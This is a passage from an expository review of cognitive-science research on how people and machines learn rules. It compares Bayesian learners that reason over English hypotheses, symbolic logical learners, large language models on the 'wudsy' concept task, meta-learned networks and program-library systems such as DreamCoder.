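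The prior measures how natural a rule sounds, and Ellis estimates it from people's answers. A ready-made neural network turns each English rule into a list of 384 numbers, φ(C), which capture aspects of the sentence's meaning. The prior is then

p(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

where θ is a list of 384 weights, one for each number. Ellis chooses the weights that make the model's predictions match people's answers as closely as possible. If r is the share of people who said that an item belongs and p is the model's probability for it, the weights maximise the sum of r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p) over all the items. Nobody has to ask the participants what rule they had in mind. The sentences are a hidden step between the examples and the yes-or-no answers.

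### The number game

Ellis first applied the model to the number game, a task that Joshua Tenenbaum devised in the 1990s. Participants see one or more numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers up to 100 are to belong. Here the likelihood of a single example is

p(X | C) = (1 − ε) × 1[X ∈ C] / |C| + ε / 100

where 1[X ∈ C] is 1 if the number fits the rule and 0 if it does not, |C| is how many numbers from 1 to 100 fit the rule, and ε is a small chance that the example is random. Dividing by |C| favours narrow rules, in line with the size principle. The table shows four rules with ε set to zero.

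| Rule | Numbers that fit | Likelihood of 16 | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50 | 0.02 | 0.00000016 |
| Power of two | 7 | 0.14 | 0.00042 |
| Square number | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ends in 6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

After four examples, "power of two" is about 2,600 times as likely to have produced them as "even". After the single example 16, the rule is much less certain. If these were the only candidates and had equal priors, the number 64 would have a 72 per cent chance of belonging, because it fits every rule except "ends in 6". People put it at around 50 per cent. The tuned prior can reduce gaps like this by changing how much each rule counts at the start. Ellis also fits a parameter that sharpens or flattens the weights, and two more that convert probabilities into ratings.

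With 50 to 100 proposals, the tuned model matched people's ratings very closely. An untuned prior, taken directly from an existing language model, did reasonably well. The fit was poor when the language model wrote proposals without seeing the examples, because there are far too many possible number rules to guess the right ones without them. GPT-4, the strongest language model Ellis tried, gave answers quite unlike people's when it judged the numbers directly.

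To compare formats, another version replaced English with Python. The language model wrote its hypotheses as Python functions from the start, and the prior scored the code. The fit was significantly worse, even with a tuned prior. The English version also translates its rules into Python before testing them, so this result doesn't rule out that people think in something like code. The two versions differ in which rules they generate and how much probability they assign to each. People's sense of which number rules are likely therefore seems to follow English descriptions better than Python ones. "A power of two" is a familiar English phrase, while the corresponding function may need a loop or a logarithm. A programming language with "power of" as a primitive would remove that particular disadvantage.

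The data are also limited, consisting of the average ratings of eight people for eight sets of examples. Ellis always tested the model on ratings that were not used for tuning, but the tuning did use the same people's ratings of other numbers for the same set. Predicting a rating for 32 is easier for a model already fitted to the ratings for 8 and 64.

### "Wudsy" in English

The experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues is a much larger test. Ellis used the first 15 of the 25 sets for each concept, because most of the learning happens early and the model is expensive to run. After each set, GPT-4 proposed 100 new rules, and the model weighed them together with all the earlier proposals. The likelihood accounts for human error in much the same way as in the original analysis.

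The model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's responses (R² = 0.81), and its accuracy on the task was within 3 per cent of theirs. GPT-4 alone did much worse on both measures. A Bayesian learner with a logical language of 28 primitives fitted the responses slightly less well than Ellis's model, despite making about a billion proposals. It also had an advantage over the participants, because its pool of hypotheses included rules it had found using later sets and other concepts.

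Because the model's hypotheses are in English, researchers can read them to find out why it makes a mistake. For one concept, an object was "wudsy" if it was blue and the largest in its set. Both the model and the participants made errors that fit a simpler rule, "the largest blue object". The two rules differ when the largest object in the set is not blue, because the true rule then excludes every object while the simpler one picks out the largest blue one.

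The narrow lead over the logical learner is weak evidence for English as a format. Ellis's prior has 384 adjustable numbers, while the logical learner's has roughly one for each of its 28 primitives. Tuning Ellis's prior was critical for these concepts, because the untuned prior is too sensitive to how GPT-4 happens to phrase a rule. The test sequences reuse the concepts from tuning, so tuning can fit a flexible prior to the particular rules being tested. GPT-4's instructions for proposing rules also include three sample rules, one of which, that another object has the same colour, is a concept that participants had to learn. One sample cannot explain a good fit across more than a hundred concepts, but the samples do indicate what kind of rule to expect.

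### Two rules that the logical learner could not state

Ellis therefore added two concepts that were not on the original list, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen people, recruited mostly from Ellis's department, each learned one of them. The model kept the prior it had learned from the original concepts. It predicted that people would learn the majority-colour concept after two sets, which they did, and the least-common-colour concept after four, when they needed three.

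The logical learner could not learn either concept, because no combination of its 28 primitives expresses them. The researchers who chose those primitives had not anticipated rules that compare the number of objects of each colour. Ellis points out that first-order logic could express both rules if it also had primitives for the size of a set and for quantifying over colours.

This example shows how much the results of the earlier comparison depended on its list of concepts. In that comparison, quantifiers over features, such as "some colour", made the fit worse. Yet people easily learn a rule about the most common colour, and that rule seems to need a similar quantifier. A researcher who had included more rules like this one might have concluded that such quantifiers are among people's primitives.

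The word "majority" may exist because people already found the concept useful and easy to grasp, so we can't conclude that people have the concept because they speak English. Andreas and colleagues make the related observation that "left of the circle" is easy to say, whereas "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column" is not. If people create words for the things they already think about, English will be a good guide to their concepts whatever format those concepts have. Ellis needs to assume only this. He calls natural language a "heuristic approximation" to an inner language of thought, and cites strong evidence that people can think without engaging the brain's language areas.

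### Ambiguity and the translation into code

Ambiguity is a serious fault in a format for rules. "Wudsy objects are the same colour as the largest object" is unclear when a blue object and a green one tie for largest. The participants who wrote "tallest" for two different rules also didn't specify how to treat ties. A learner with only the sentence could not tell whether some examples support or contradict it.

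Ellis's model avoids the problem by translating each sentence into Python, where the program must handle a tie in a definite way. The translator always gives its most probable output, so each sentence has exactly one meaning. Ellis describes this as deferring the problem and leaves open whether language models could ever write English precise enough to make the code unnecessary.

For anyone who believes that the sentence itself is the hypothesis, this concedes a great deal. The program alone determines which objects belong to the concept, and therefore every likelihood and every prediction. The English determines only which programs the model considers and how probable each one is at the start. Ellis acknowledges that one can read the whole model as an ordinary program learner with an unusual prior:

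p(program) = Σ p(sentence) × p(program | sentence), summed over all sentences.

A defender of the language of thought could adopt this equation unchanged. On that reading, people test hypotheses in a precise inner code, and their experience of English influences which hypotheses occur to them.

The code can be replaced, but each alternative has a weakness. Carruthers appeals to Logical Form, a level of grammar that separates some of the meanings a single string of words can have. "Every circle touches a square" has one structure if all the circles touch the same square, and another if each may touch a different one. But grammar doesn't determine what happens when two objects tie for largest, or how big an object must be to count as large. Andreas and colleagues had a neural network apply each description directly to the pictures, and Ellis mentions this as an option that would allow fuzzier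 comparisons. The network's connection strengths then determine what a sentence means, and the network may not apply the sentence consistently from one object to the next.

Precision could also be a flaw in a model of people. Someone who has learned "tallest" from sets without ties may have no view about ties until one comes up. A program that specifies how to handle ties would then include an answer the person doesn't have. If people's hypotheses are as vague as English sentences, those who have never seen a tie should disagree about the first one and be slow to answer. If their hypotheses are more like programs, they should answer as quickly as usual, though they might still disagree because their programs might differ. Neither Ellis nor Piantadosi and colleagues tested this.

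### English against code in artificial learners

For a machine, the choice between English and code is partly practical, and experiments can measure its effect. Andreas and colleagues compared the two formats on string editing, where a learner sees five words changed according to a rule and has to change a sixth in the same way. People had described the rules in English, and the researchers also had each rule as a regular expression, a formal notation for patterns in text. The table gives the percentage of words that the system changed correctly. A comparable network that used no descriptions changed 66% correctly.

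| Condition | English | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|
| The system writes one description and uses it | 66 | 60 |
| The system writes 100 and uses the best | 80 | 76 |
| The system receives a description from the data set | 75 | 88 |
| The system writes its own, and an exact interpreter applies them | – | 90 |

English did better than regular expressions when the system had to learn both to write descriptions and to apply them. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the variety of the human descriptions helped the network learn which features of a word matter. That variety also explains why the system did worse with the human descriptions than with its own, since some participants had written things like "I have no idea". Regular expressions did better when they were guaranteed to be correct, and best when they were applied by an exact interpreter, which English lacks. These results favour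 English for learning from people and code for applying a rule without error.

Modern language models can write both English and code, so a designer no longer has to choose between them. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, give every hypothesis an English description, whose length sets the prior, and a Python program, which sets the likelihood. They argue that code can state things that are hard to put precisely in English, such as the shape of a handwritten character or the exact rules of a board game, and that English is better for looser ideas. In one of their tasks, a shopping assistant works out which product a customer wants by asking questions. A Python program generally cannot decide whether a shampoo fits the customer's answer, so in this task a language model makes that judgement and no code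 is used. The paper compares whole models, so its results do not isolate how much the English or the code contributes to the fit with human behaviour.

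## Neural networks that learn rules without written hypotheses

Ellis's model uses a neural network to write hypotheses and ordinary computer code to test them. On the neural-network view, a network can learn a rule by itself, without having logical symbols built in or writing the rule down.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic objection, the argument from systematicity, in their 1988 article *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They accept that one can wire a network to produce almost any pattern of behaviour, but deny that networks explain systematicity. A network might have a unit for the thought that a square is larger than a triangle but none for the thought that a triangle is larger than a square.

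Engineers could instead wire a network to store and rearrange symbols, as a computer's circuits do. The network would then be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would call an account of it a theory of implementation. Such a theory would describe how a brain runs a language of thought, much as a theory of molecules describes what rocks and rivers consist of without replacing geology. *Systematicity redux* concludes that a network theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and is not a rival to the language-of-thought hypothesis if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought.

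To escape the dilemma, a network would have to be systematic for some reason other than combining symbols. Lacking explicit rules is not enough, because an ordinary computer can lack them too. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that its designers can wire a program into the hardware, so that the machine follows rules it does not store. However, it still has to store the symbols it works on. On the language-of-thought view, a learner that tests hypotheses in rule induction has to store them as symbols too, because it builds, compares and revises them. A network that learned rules as people do, without any internal state that served as a hypothesis with separable parts, would therefore be a real alternative.

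### Ten language models learn "wudsy"

Alyssa Loo, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman looked for such an alternative in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They gave ten large language models the sequences from the wudsy experiment, replacing the pictures with phrases such as "medium blue rectangle". Each model saw the earlier sets with their correct labels and then labelled the objects in the next set. The table shows the percentage of correct labels in the last quarter of each sequence, when a learner has seen the most evidence. Of the 112 rules, 34 need only Boolean connectives and 78 need quantifiers.

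| Learner | Boolean rules | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | 74 |
| Gemma 7B | 97 | 78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95 | 75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 92 | 74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 89 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86 | 70 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 83 | 67 |
| Gemma 2B | 81 | 75 |
| GPT-2 XL (14 sets only) | 72 | 67 |
| GPT-2 (14 sets only) | 70 | 71 |

Three models did at least as well as people on the Boolean rules, and Gemma 7B, a fairly small model from Google, nearly matched people on the rules with quantifiers. But high accuracy on the rules with quantifiers is weak evidence that a model has found them, because models, like people, can often get the right answer from a rule about an object's own features even when the true rule refers to other objects. GPT-2 scored only three points lower on these rules than GPT-4, a much newer and stronger model.

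GPT-4's results are also hard to reproduce. Ellis had found it much less accurate than people on the same task. Loo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the wording of the instructions or from changes OpenAI made to the model. When they repeated their test in March 2025, 11 months after the original, GPT-4's score on rules with quantifiers fell from 74 to 69 per cent.

### The rules that GPT-4 stated

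A model could label objects accurately without having anything like a logical rule. In a second experiment, Loo and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to describe its rule before labelling each new set. They translated the descriptions into Python to check each rule against the evidence and GPT-4's own labels. They compared these rules with the single most probable rule from a Bayesian learner with first-order quantifiers.

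| Percentage | GPT-4, Boolean rules | Bayesian learner, Boolean rules | GPT-4, rules with quantifiers | Bayesian learner, rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's labels that agree with its own rule | 96.3 | 90.2 | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Known labels that the rule gets right | 90.1 | 95.7 | 76.6 | 88.9 |
| Final rules equivalent to the true one | 44.1 | 82.4 | 0 | 22.7 |

The figures for labels on the rules with quantifiers come from a sample of 16 rules. The Bayesian learner sometimes gives labels that don't match its own rule because its settings, fitted to people's answers, include some random labelling.

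GPT-4 tended to string features together. When "wudsy" meant "blue or small", its final rule was "small triangle or rectangle", which got 70 per cent of the known labels right. When the word meant "one of the smallest", GPT-4 listed combinations of size and shape that got only 35 per cent right. GPT-4 was told that the rule might depend on the other objects in the group, yet only 4.4 per cent of the rules in the sample used quantifiers. The Bayesian learner also made odd choices. For "circle and blue", it chose "larger than itself", which is true of no object but got 91 per cent of the labels right because few of the objects were blue circles.

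Loo and colleagues take the close agreement between GPT-4's rules and its labels as a sign that both come from a common representation. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4, which wrote the rule first, read the labels off its own sentence. If so, the experiment shows a model using natural language as its format, but reveals little about how the network labels objects when it writes no rule. Having to state a rule also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 99 to 93 per cent on Boolean rules and from 74 to 69 per cent on the others. This suggests that GPT-4 relied at least partly on something else when it didn't have to state a rule.

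Because GPT-4's descriptions were long, Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may add features to fit new examples rather than strongly prefer short rules. But other experiments make these descriptions a doubtful guide even to GPT-4, because a network can apparently favour simple rules in its predictions and still describe its rules at length. In a test reported in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), the examples fitted both a simple rule about one digit in a string and a complex rule about the majority of three digits. GPT-4's predictions followed the simple rule until the examples ruled it out, and then followed the complex one. Leroy Z. (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, likewise found that several models learn number concepts better when the concepts have shorter logical descriptions.

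### A network tuned on people's answers

Loo and colleagues used Gemma 7B, whose connection strengths Google has made public, to compare a network with people object by object. They fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, on one sequence for each rule. For an object that 70 per cent of participants had called wudsy, for example, they adjusted the network to give "True" a probability close to 0.7. They then tested it on the other sequence, as Piantadosi and colleagues had done with their logical models.

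The tuned network accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's responses, compared with 81 per cent for Ellis's model. Tuning on the correct labels instead made the network more accurate but less like people, accounting for 57.6 per cent of the variation. The tuned network had therefore learned people's characteristic mistakes as well as the rules. On most rules, its accuracy rose and fell at the same points in the sequence as people's did. The Bayesian learner mastered more rules, including some that people generally failed to learn, but the course of its learning often differed from theirs.

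The tuned network did little better than guessing when the rule was "the same colour as another object", a failure that the average obscures. People and the Bayesian learner reached high accuracy on this rule. Rules like it are among the most important to the dispute about format because they supplied the main evidence that people use quantifiers.

A network could also fit people's answers by learning a separate trick for each rule, since the test sequences were based on the same rules as the tuning sequences. In their last experiment, Loo and colleagues left 20 of the 112 rules out of the tuning. The network predicted people's answers on those rules about as well as a network tuned on all 112. This is good evidence against separate tricks, although some of the 20 rules were not very new. For example, "circle or not blue, but not both" picks out exactly the same objects as the denial of "circle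 or blue, but not both", which was among the tuning rules.

Tuning helped much less with two rules that had new content, Ellis's "majority colour" and "least common colour" rules. Tuning on the original rules hardly changed how the network handled either one, and adding the least-common-colour rule to the tuning raised the R² for the majority-colour rule only from 0 to 0.22. Ellis's model predicted fairly well when people would learn each rule, though its prior had never been tuned on either. Loo and colleagues think that tuning mostly changes how readily the network uses concepts it already has, which would explain why tuning transfers only to rules with familiar parts.

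### Whether the network is a rival theory

Loo and colleagues set two conditions for treating a language model as a rival theory of human reasoning. It must fit people's behaviour at least as well as the symbolic models do, and it must not merely implement those models. They argue that their results make implementation unlikely, because a network that ran the Bayesian learner should not fit people better than that learner does or produce rules so different from its rules. They leave open whether the difference lies in the logical operators, in how the network chooses between hypotheses, or in both.

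This argument combines results from two networks, and Loo and colleagues did not show that any single network both states the unusual rules and closely matches people's answers. GPT-4 stated the rules, but its answers match people's only loosely, with an R² below 0.5. The tuned Gemma matches people closely, but nobody asked it to state its rules.

A network that differs from a particular Bayesian learner might still implement a language of thought that nobody has described yet. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes whether a network implements some language of thought from whether it implements a particular model that researchers already had in mind. Differences from one Bayesian learner bear mainly on the second question. Loo and colleagues themselves say that certain language models qualify if having logical concepts is part of what makes something a language of thought. A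 new language of thought would be an interesting discovery, but it would confirm Fodor's general claim.

Another worry is that the tuned parameters are hard to interpret. Tuning adjusted about 2 per cent of the network's parameters, or more than a hundred million, whereas Ellis's prior has 384. The test on unseen rules shows that the network did not simply memorise answers, but it doesn't show what the adjusted parameters represent. In a logical model, a fitted parameter might be the prior probability of "or", which is already a small claim about the mind.

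Training on human text also limits what the network can show about where logical concepts come from. Loo and colleagues hope that a successful network would explain how people acquire such concepts. But Gemma learned from text by people who already had words for "and", "every" and "not", and it received each object as a phrase with size, colour and shape already separated. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that large language models train on trillions of words or parts of words, while a person learns a language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words. Networks trained on amounts closer to a child's do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Gemma's success is therefore evidence that a general-purpose network can extract something like logic from a vast record of human language, but not that an infant could do so.

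Griffiths and colleagues propose that logic and grammar describe the problem a mind has to solve and its ideal solution, while networks describe the process by which people approximate that solution. This would make networks a rival to part of the language-of-thought hypothesis, because "blue or a circle" could accurately summarise someone's judgements even if nothing in their head corresponded to "or". Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might instead produce these judgements by implementing symbols, and think researchers will have to look inside the networks to find out.

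Researchers have found some mechanisms inside neural networks that resemble symbols. After a network has seen a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, they can extract a pattern of its activity and insert it in a new context to make the network do the same task. The pattern is close to a separate, reusable part for "opposite". Other mechanisms are less like symbols, such as one that identifies who received something in a sentence but fails after small changes to the sentence's structure. Similar studies of networks learning "wudsy" could show whether a network reuses one mechanism for "or" across different rules.

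### Comparisons with newer models

The ten models that Loo and colleagues tested are all old by 2026 standards. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied two newer ones on a different rule-induction task, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each problem shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the learner must apply it to a new grid. On 400 problems, Qwen3.5-27B was right 81 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 72 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for people on a single attempt.

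LeGris and colleagues focused mainly on mistakes. They started from a program that solves the problem and had a language model edit a few lines until the program produced the same wrong grid as a particular person or network. This reproduced about half of people's errors and 51 to 63 per cent of the networks' errors, depending on the network and how long it reasoned. For both people and networks, the edited programs were shorter than the correct ones by more than the editing method itself would explain. GPT-OSS-120B oversimplified more when it had less time to reason. People and networks also often followed rules that fit only some of the examples.

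Despite these similarities, people and networks differed in which problems they found hard. Success rates on individual problems correlated only weakly between people and networks (0.30 to 0.34), and more strongly between networks (0.49 to 0.82). LeGris and colleagues present the edited programs as descriptions of the rule behind an answer, not of how a person or network reached it, so they do not show that either kind of learner thinks in programs.

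Both networks are reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. This makes them poor examples of learning without written hypotheses, because they can write a candidate rule in words and check it against the examples. If such models match people better than Gemma does, the reason might be their use of natural language as a format.

Research on deduction also suggests that better logic alone doesn't make a model more like people. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with people on "if … then" sentences in four languages. Some models followed the logical definition of "if" perfectly but missed the extra meaning that people read into such sentences. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that reasoning models match everyday reasoning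 nearly perfectly when it agrees with textbook logic, but much less well when the two diverge.

### Networks trained on symbolic tasks

Large language models pick up their preferences from text that nobody designed for the purpose. Researchers can also train a network deliberately to favour the rules that a symbolic model favours. The usual method is meta-learning, in which a network practises on thousands of small learning problems so that it will learn the next one quickly. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used it to transfer the prior of the Rational Rules model to a network. For each of 10,000 concepts, they took four steps:

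1. Draw a rule at random from the Rational Rules grammar, so that short rules come up more often.
2. Label some objects according to the rule, with occasional wrong labels.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on those examples and test it on all 16 possible objects.
4. Adjust the original network's connection strengths so that a copy trained in this way would make fewer errors on the test.

In symbols, the procedure looks for the starting strengths θ that minimise

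Σ L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ)), summed over the practice concepts.

Here L_train and L_test are the errors on the examples and on the test, and ∇L_train(θ) is the direction in which the error on the examples rises fastest. The expression in brackets is the network's connection strengths after one learning step of size α in the opposite direction. The procedure looks for strengths that solve the problems well after a little learning, even if they don't solve them beforehand.

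The trained network's answers matched people's with an R² of 0.95 on the nine-example category that psychologists had used as evidence against rules, compared with 0.98 for Rational Rules. A network without the practice gave every object the same probability and had an R² of 0. The trained network also reproduced the usual order of difficulty for Shepard's six types. It has one practical advantage over Rational Rules: it changes with each example, so a single copy can simulate the whole course of learning, whereas Rational Rules considers all the examples at once.

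The network did badly on a category whose rule is that the third and fourth features match. For the last round of training, its R² was 0.56, compared with 0.95 for Rational Rules. Marinescu and colleagues explain that this rule is long when written as an "or" of "ands", so it has a low prior and the network had rarely practised on anything like it. A symbolic learner can build a rare rule from the same parts as a common one. The network's dependence on practice is the kind of weakness one would expect from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

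Marinescu and colleagues describe such networks as "connectionist instantiations" of probabilistic models, so the networks are designed to implement those models. Behaviour alone is unlikely to distinguish the networks from the models. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues that a network trained by meta-learning should be able to capture any behaviour a Bayesian model can, because it can learn to perform Bayesian inference.

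In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) offer their network as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained it on a changing stream of tasks that required it to combine known parts in new ways, and report that it became as systematic as people. According to Griffiths and colleagues, such networks also capture the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models, because people rely partly on shortcuts that break the rules. Lake and Baroni's result refutes the claim that networks cannot be systematic. It is a weaker answer to the demand for an explanation of systematicity, since the researchers chose training tasks that reward systematic answers. It also leaves open whether the network meets that demand by building symbols internally.

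Researchers have recently disputed whether meta-learning transfers a prior. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used it to train a network that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, from a few examples. The network appeared to do about as well as a Bayesian learner. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that meta-learning only gives the network a good starting point. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the evidence throughout, whereas nothing in the network's later training refers to a prior. When they continued that training beyond the few rounds McCoy and Griffiths used, the network fitted the examples more and more closely but did worse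 on strings it had not seen.

They also tested it on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". After 1,000 examples with up to 16 of each letter, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it could recognise where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 of each letter, and training on 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner found the rule itself, which works for strings of any length.

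*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) proposes that practice gives such networks reusable mechanisms, such as a counter, that make later tasks easier. A language of strings like "ababab" may be simpler to describe than one of strings like "aaabbb", but only the second needs a counter. If this is right, practice on rules that require varied mechanisms is more useful than practice on simple rules. One would not expect this if the networks were learning a preference for simplicity.

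On this evidence, the network that McCoy and Griffiths trained does not fully implement the Bayesian learner it imitates, because the two behave differently on long strings. This difference does not yet make the network a better theory of people than the Bayesian learner. A person who understands "the same number of b's as a's" can check a string of 50 a's and 50 b's by counting, while the network fails on such a string.

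## How a learner finds the right rule among so many

A learner with an inner language can exactly state a rule such as "the same number of b's as a's", but it first has to find that rule among all the others the language can express. Spelke calls this difficulty the "curse of a compositional mind".

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, give a rough formula for the cost of a search:

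cost ≈ breadth^depth

Depth is the number of choices that go into a rule, and breadth is the number of likely options at each choice. With 28 options at each choice, there are 784 combinations of two choices, 17 million of five and about 300 trillion of ten. Many of these combinations are ungrammatical, but the number of meaningful ones grows in much the same way.

The logical learner in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* had 28 primitives and searched by a random walk over formulas. It made a million proposals for each set of objects, or about a billion in total, but these contained only about 45,000 distinct concepts. A person considering one rule per second would need more than 11 days to consider a million.

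Giving the learner fewer concepts to begin with does not necessarily help, because removing primitives reduces breadth but makes rules longer, as the NAND language shows. The formula therefore supports Margolis and Laurence (2024), who deny in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* that the curse is a principled reason to posit less innate structure.

### Storing useful fragments

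Programmers keep long programs manageable by naming any piece of code that they use repeatedly. Dechter (2018), in *Using the Language of Thought*, describes a learner that does the same while it works through many related problems. The method, called exploration-compression, repeats four steps:

1. List the most probable programs under the current grammar, up to a fixed number.
2. Test each program on every problem.
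3. Find fragments that recur in the successful programs and store them as new primitives.
4. Make each primitive as probable as its use in the successful programs suggests.

Dechter tested the method on 1,000 functions of the form ax² + bx + c, with coefficients from 0 to 9. The learner's only arithmetic primitives were 0, 1, addition and multiplication, so even the number 9 needed a long expression. With 10,000 programs per round, the learner solved nearly all the functions within 15 rounds. A plain search of the original language solved 27 with the same total of 150,000 programs. The fragments the learner stored included "add 1", "add 2" and a pattern that multiplies x by some function of x.

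The learner needs easy problems to get started. Removing only the constant functions or only the linear ones (those with no x² term) did not hurt performance, but removing both sharply reduced it. When every coefficient was at least 2, the learner solved nothing, because none of its first 10,000 programs solved a problem and so it had no solution to take a fragment from.

In another test, the learner started with NAND as its only logical operation. After practising on circuits built from "and", "or" and "not", it had stored fragments equivalent to all three, and one for exclusive-or. People could acquire their richer set of connectives in a similar way, in which case the primitives that best fit adults' answers need not be innate. The method did worse on a set of all the Boolean functions with up to three inputs, which lacks such structure. Most runs got stuck after solving about half.

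DreamCoder, a later system that learns to write programs, can also find fragments that its programs share only beneath the surface. Suppose it has solved two problems, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. In simplified form, its programs are:

- double(list) = if the list is empty, return it; otherwise put (first + first) in front of double(rest)
- decrement(list) = if the list is empty, return it; otherwise put (first − 1) in front of decrement(rest)

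The two programs differ only in what they do to the first number. If a variable f stands for that operation, a single fragment covers both:

- map(f, list) = if the list is empty, return it; otherwise put f(first) in front of map(f, rest)

With "map" in its library, DreamCoder can rewrite "double" as map(x → x + x, list) and "decrement" as map(x → x − 1, list). It can then use "map" in any later problem that applies the same operation to every item in a list. The shared code does not appear as one unbroken piece in either original program, so DreamCoder has to rewrite the programs to expose it. This example has about 10¹⁴ possible rewrites, but DreamCoder can search them in minutes because it stores their common parts only once.

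DreamCoder adds a fragment to its library only if doing so reduces the total

length of the library + length of all the solutions rewritten with it.

A fragment that helps with only one problem usually isn't worth storing. Over several rounds, fragments come to contain other fragments. On list problems, DreamCoder first stored an operation that filters a list, then used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by finding the nth largest number for each n in turn. This program makes five calls to stored operations, while the same program written in the starting primitives makes 32 calls. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find the longer version.

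Each stored fragment adds an option at every choice, so a library increases the breadth of the search while reducing its depth. The reduction in depth usually matters more. If a learner with 10 primitives needs 32 choices to build a rule, the formula gives 10³² possible sequences of choices. If adding 20 stored fragments reduces the number of choices to five, the formula gives 30⁵, or about 24 million.

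DreamCoder limits the breadth of its search by training a neural network to predict which operations a new problem will need. Half of the training problems are ones DreamCoder has already solved. It generates the other half, called "dreams", by running random programs built from its library. In drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, the full system solved nearly all the new problems, while no version missing the network or the library solved more than 60 per cent.

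### Building on earlier concepts

If people also store what they have worked out and build on it, the order in which they see examples should affect which rules they find. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested this in four experiments with 570 participants. A "magic egg" with stripes and spots touched a stick made of segments and changed its length. The rule was

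new length = stripes × old length − spots

although in half the experiments stripes and spots swapped roles. Participants saw three examples, wrote down a rule and predicted the results for eight new pairs of eggs and sticks. They then saw three more examples, with the earlier ones still on the screen, and did the same again. One group started with eggs that had only stripes and then saw eggs with both features. Another group saw the same six examples with the two halves reversed.

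| Percentage | Stripes alone first | Both features first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who wrote a complicated rule after three examples | 32 | 89 |
| Participants who wrote the true rule after all six | 38 | 6 |
| Predictions that matched the true rule after all six | 45 | 23 |

Both groups had seen the same evidence by the end, so the order would not have affected a learner who weighed every possible rule against all of it. Many participants who saw the hard examples first wrote rules with several conditions, such as one for eggs with more stripes than spots and another for eggs with equal numbers of each. Half of those who began with a complicated rule kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the easy examples.

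This difference does not show that people store and reuse fragments, because the second group may have been reluctant to give up a bad first idea. In the first group, 79 per cent of those who discovered the multiplication went on to find the whole rule, but people who are good at the first step may also be good at the second.

In a sharper test, two further groups saw six examples that never varied stripes and spots together, so "stripes × old length − spots" and "stripes × (old length − spots)" both fitted all six. People who first learn "stripes × old length" and treat it as a unit should choose the first rule, while those who start with "old length − spots" should choose the second. Among participants who saw the stripes first, about a quarter wrote the first rule and almost nobody wrote the second, as predicted. But among the 126 who saw the spots first, only five wrote the second rule,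 while 11 wrote the first.

The order therefore mattered, but reversing it did not reverse people's preference. Zhao and colleagues think that people also like to join ideas by adding or subtracting, and that some scrolled back and reconsidered the examples in a different order. Their best-fitting model accounts for this reconsideration by mixing predictions from both orders of study, in a proportion fitted to people's answers. At each step of its search, the model also stores up to three successful rules and their parts, which it then treats as primitives. A model based on Rational Rules, which has no such store, usually found the true rule once it had all six examples, so it failed to reproduce the gap between the first two groups.

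### Searching over ways to change a program

A stored fragment helps only if it suits the new problem. Programmers also know general ways to revise a program, such as replacing several similar lines with one that covers them all. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people search over such revisions.

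They tested the idea on list functions, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another. They wrote 250 of them and assigned ten at random to each participant. On each of 11 trials per function, the participant saw a list, typed the list they thought the rule would produce, and then saw the correct one. They analyzed data from 389 people. An easy function turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. A harder one outputs the third, second and first numbers of the input, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, and about half the participants never worked it out.

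People were right 52 per cent of the time on the 100 functions that Rule and colleagues used to compare models, although a random guess would almost never get the whole list right. Participants who reported no programming experience did almost as well as those with substantial experience (49 versus 53 per cent).

The model, MPL, has ordinary primitives such as "first number in the list" and eight operations that transform whole programs. It can find the doubling rule in three moves:

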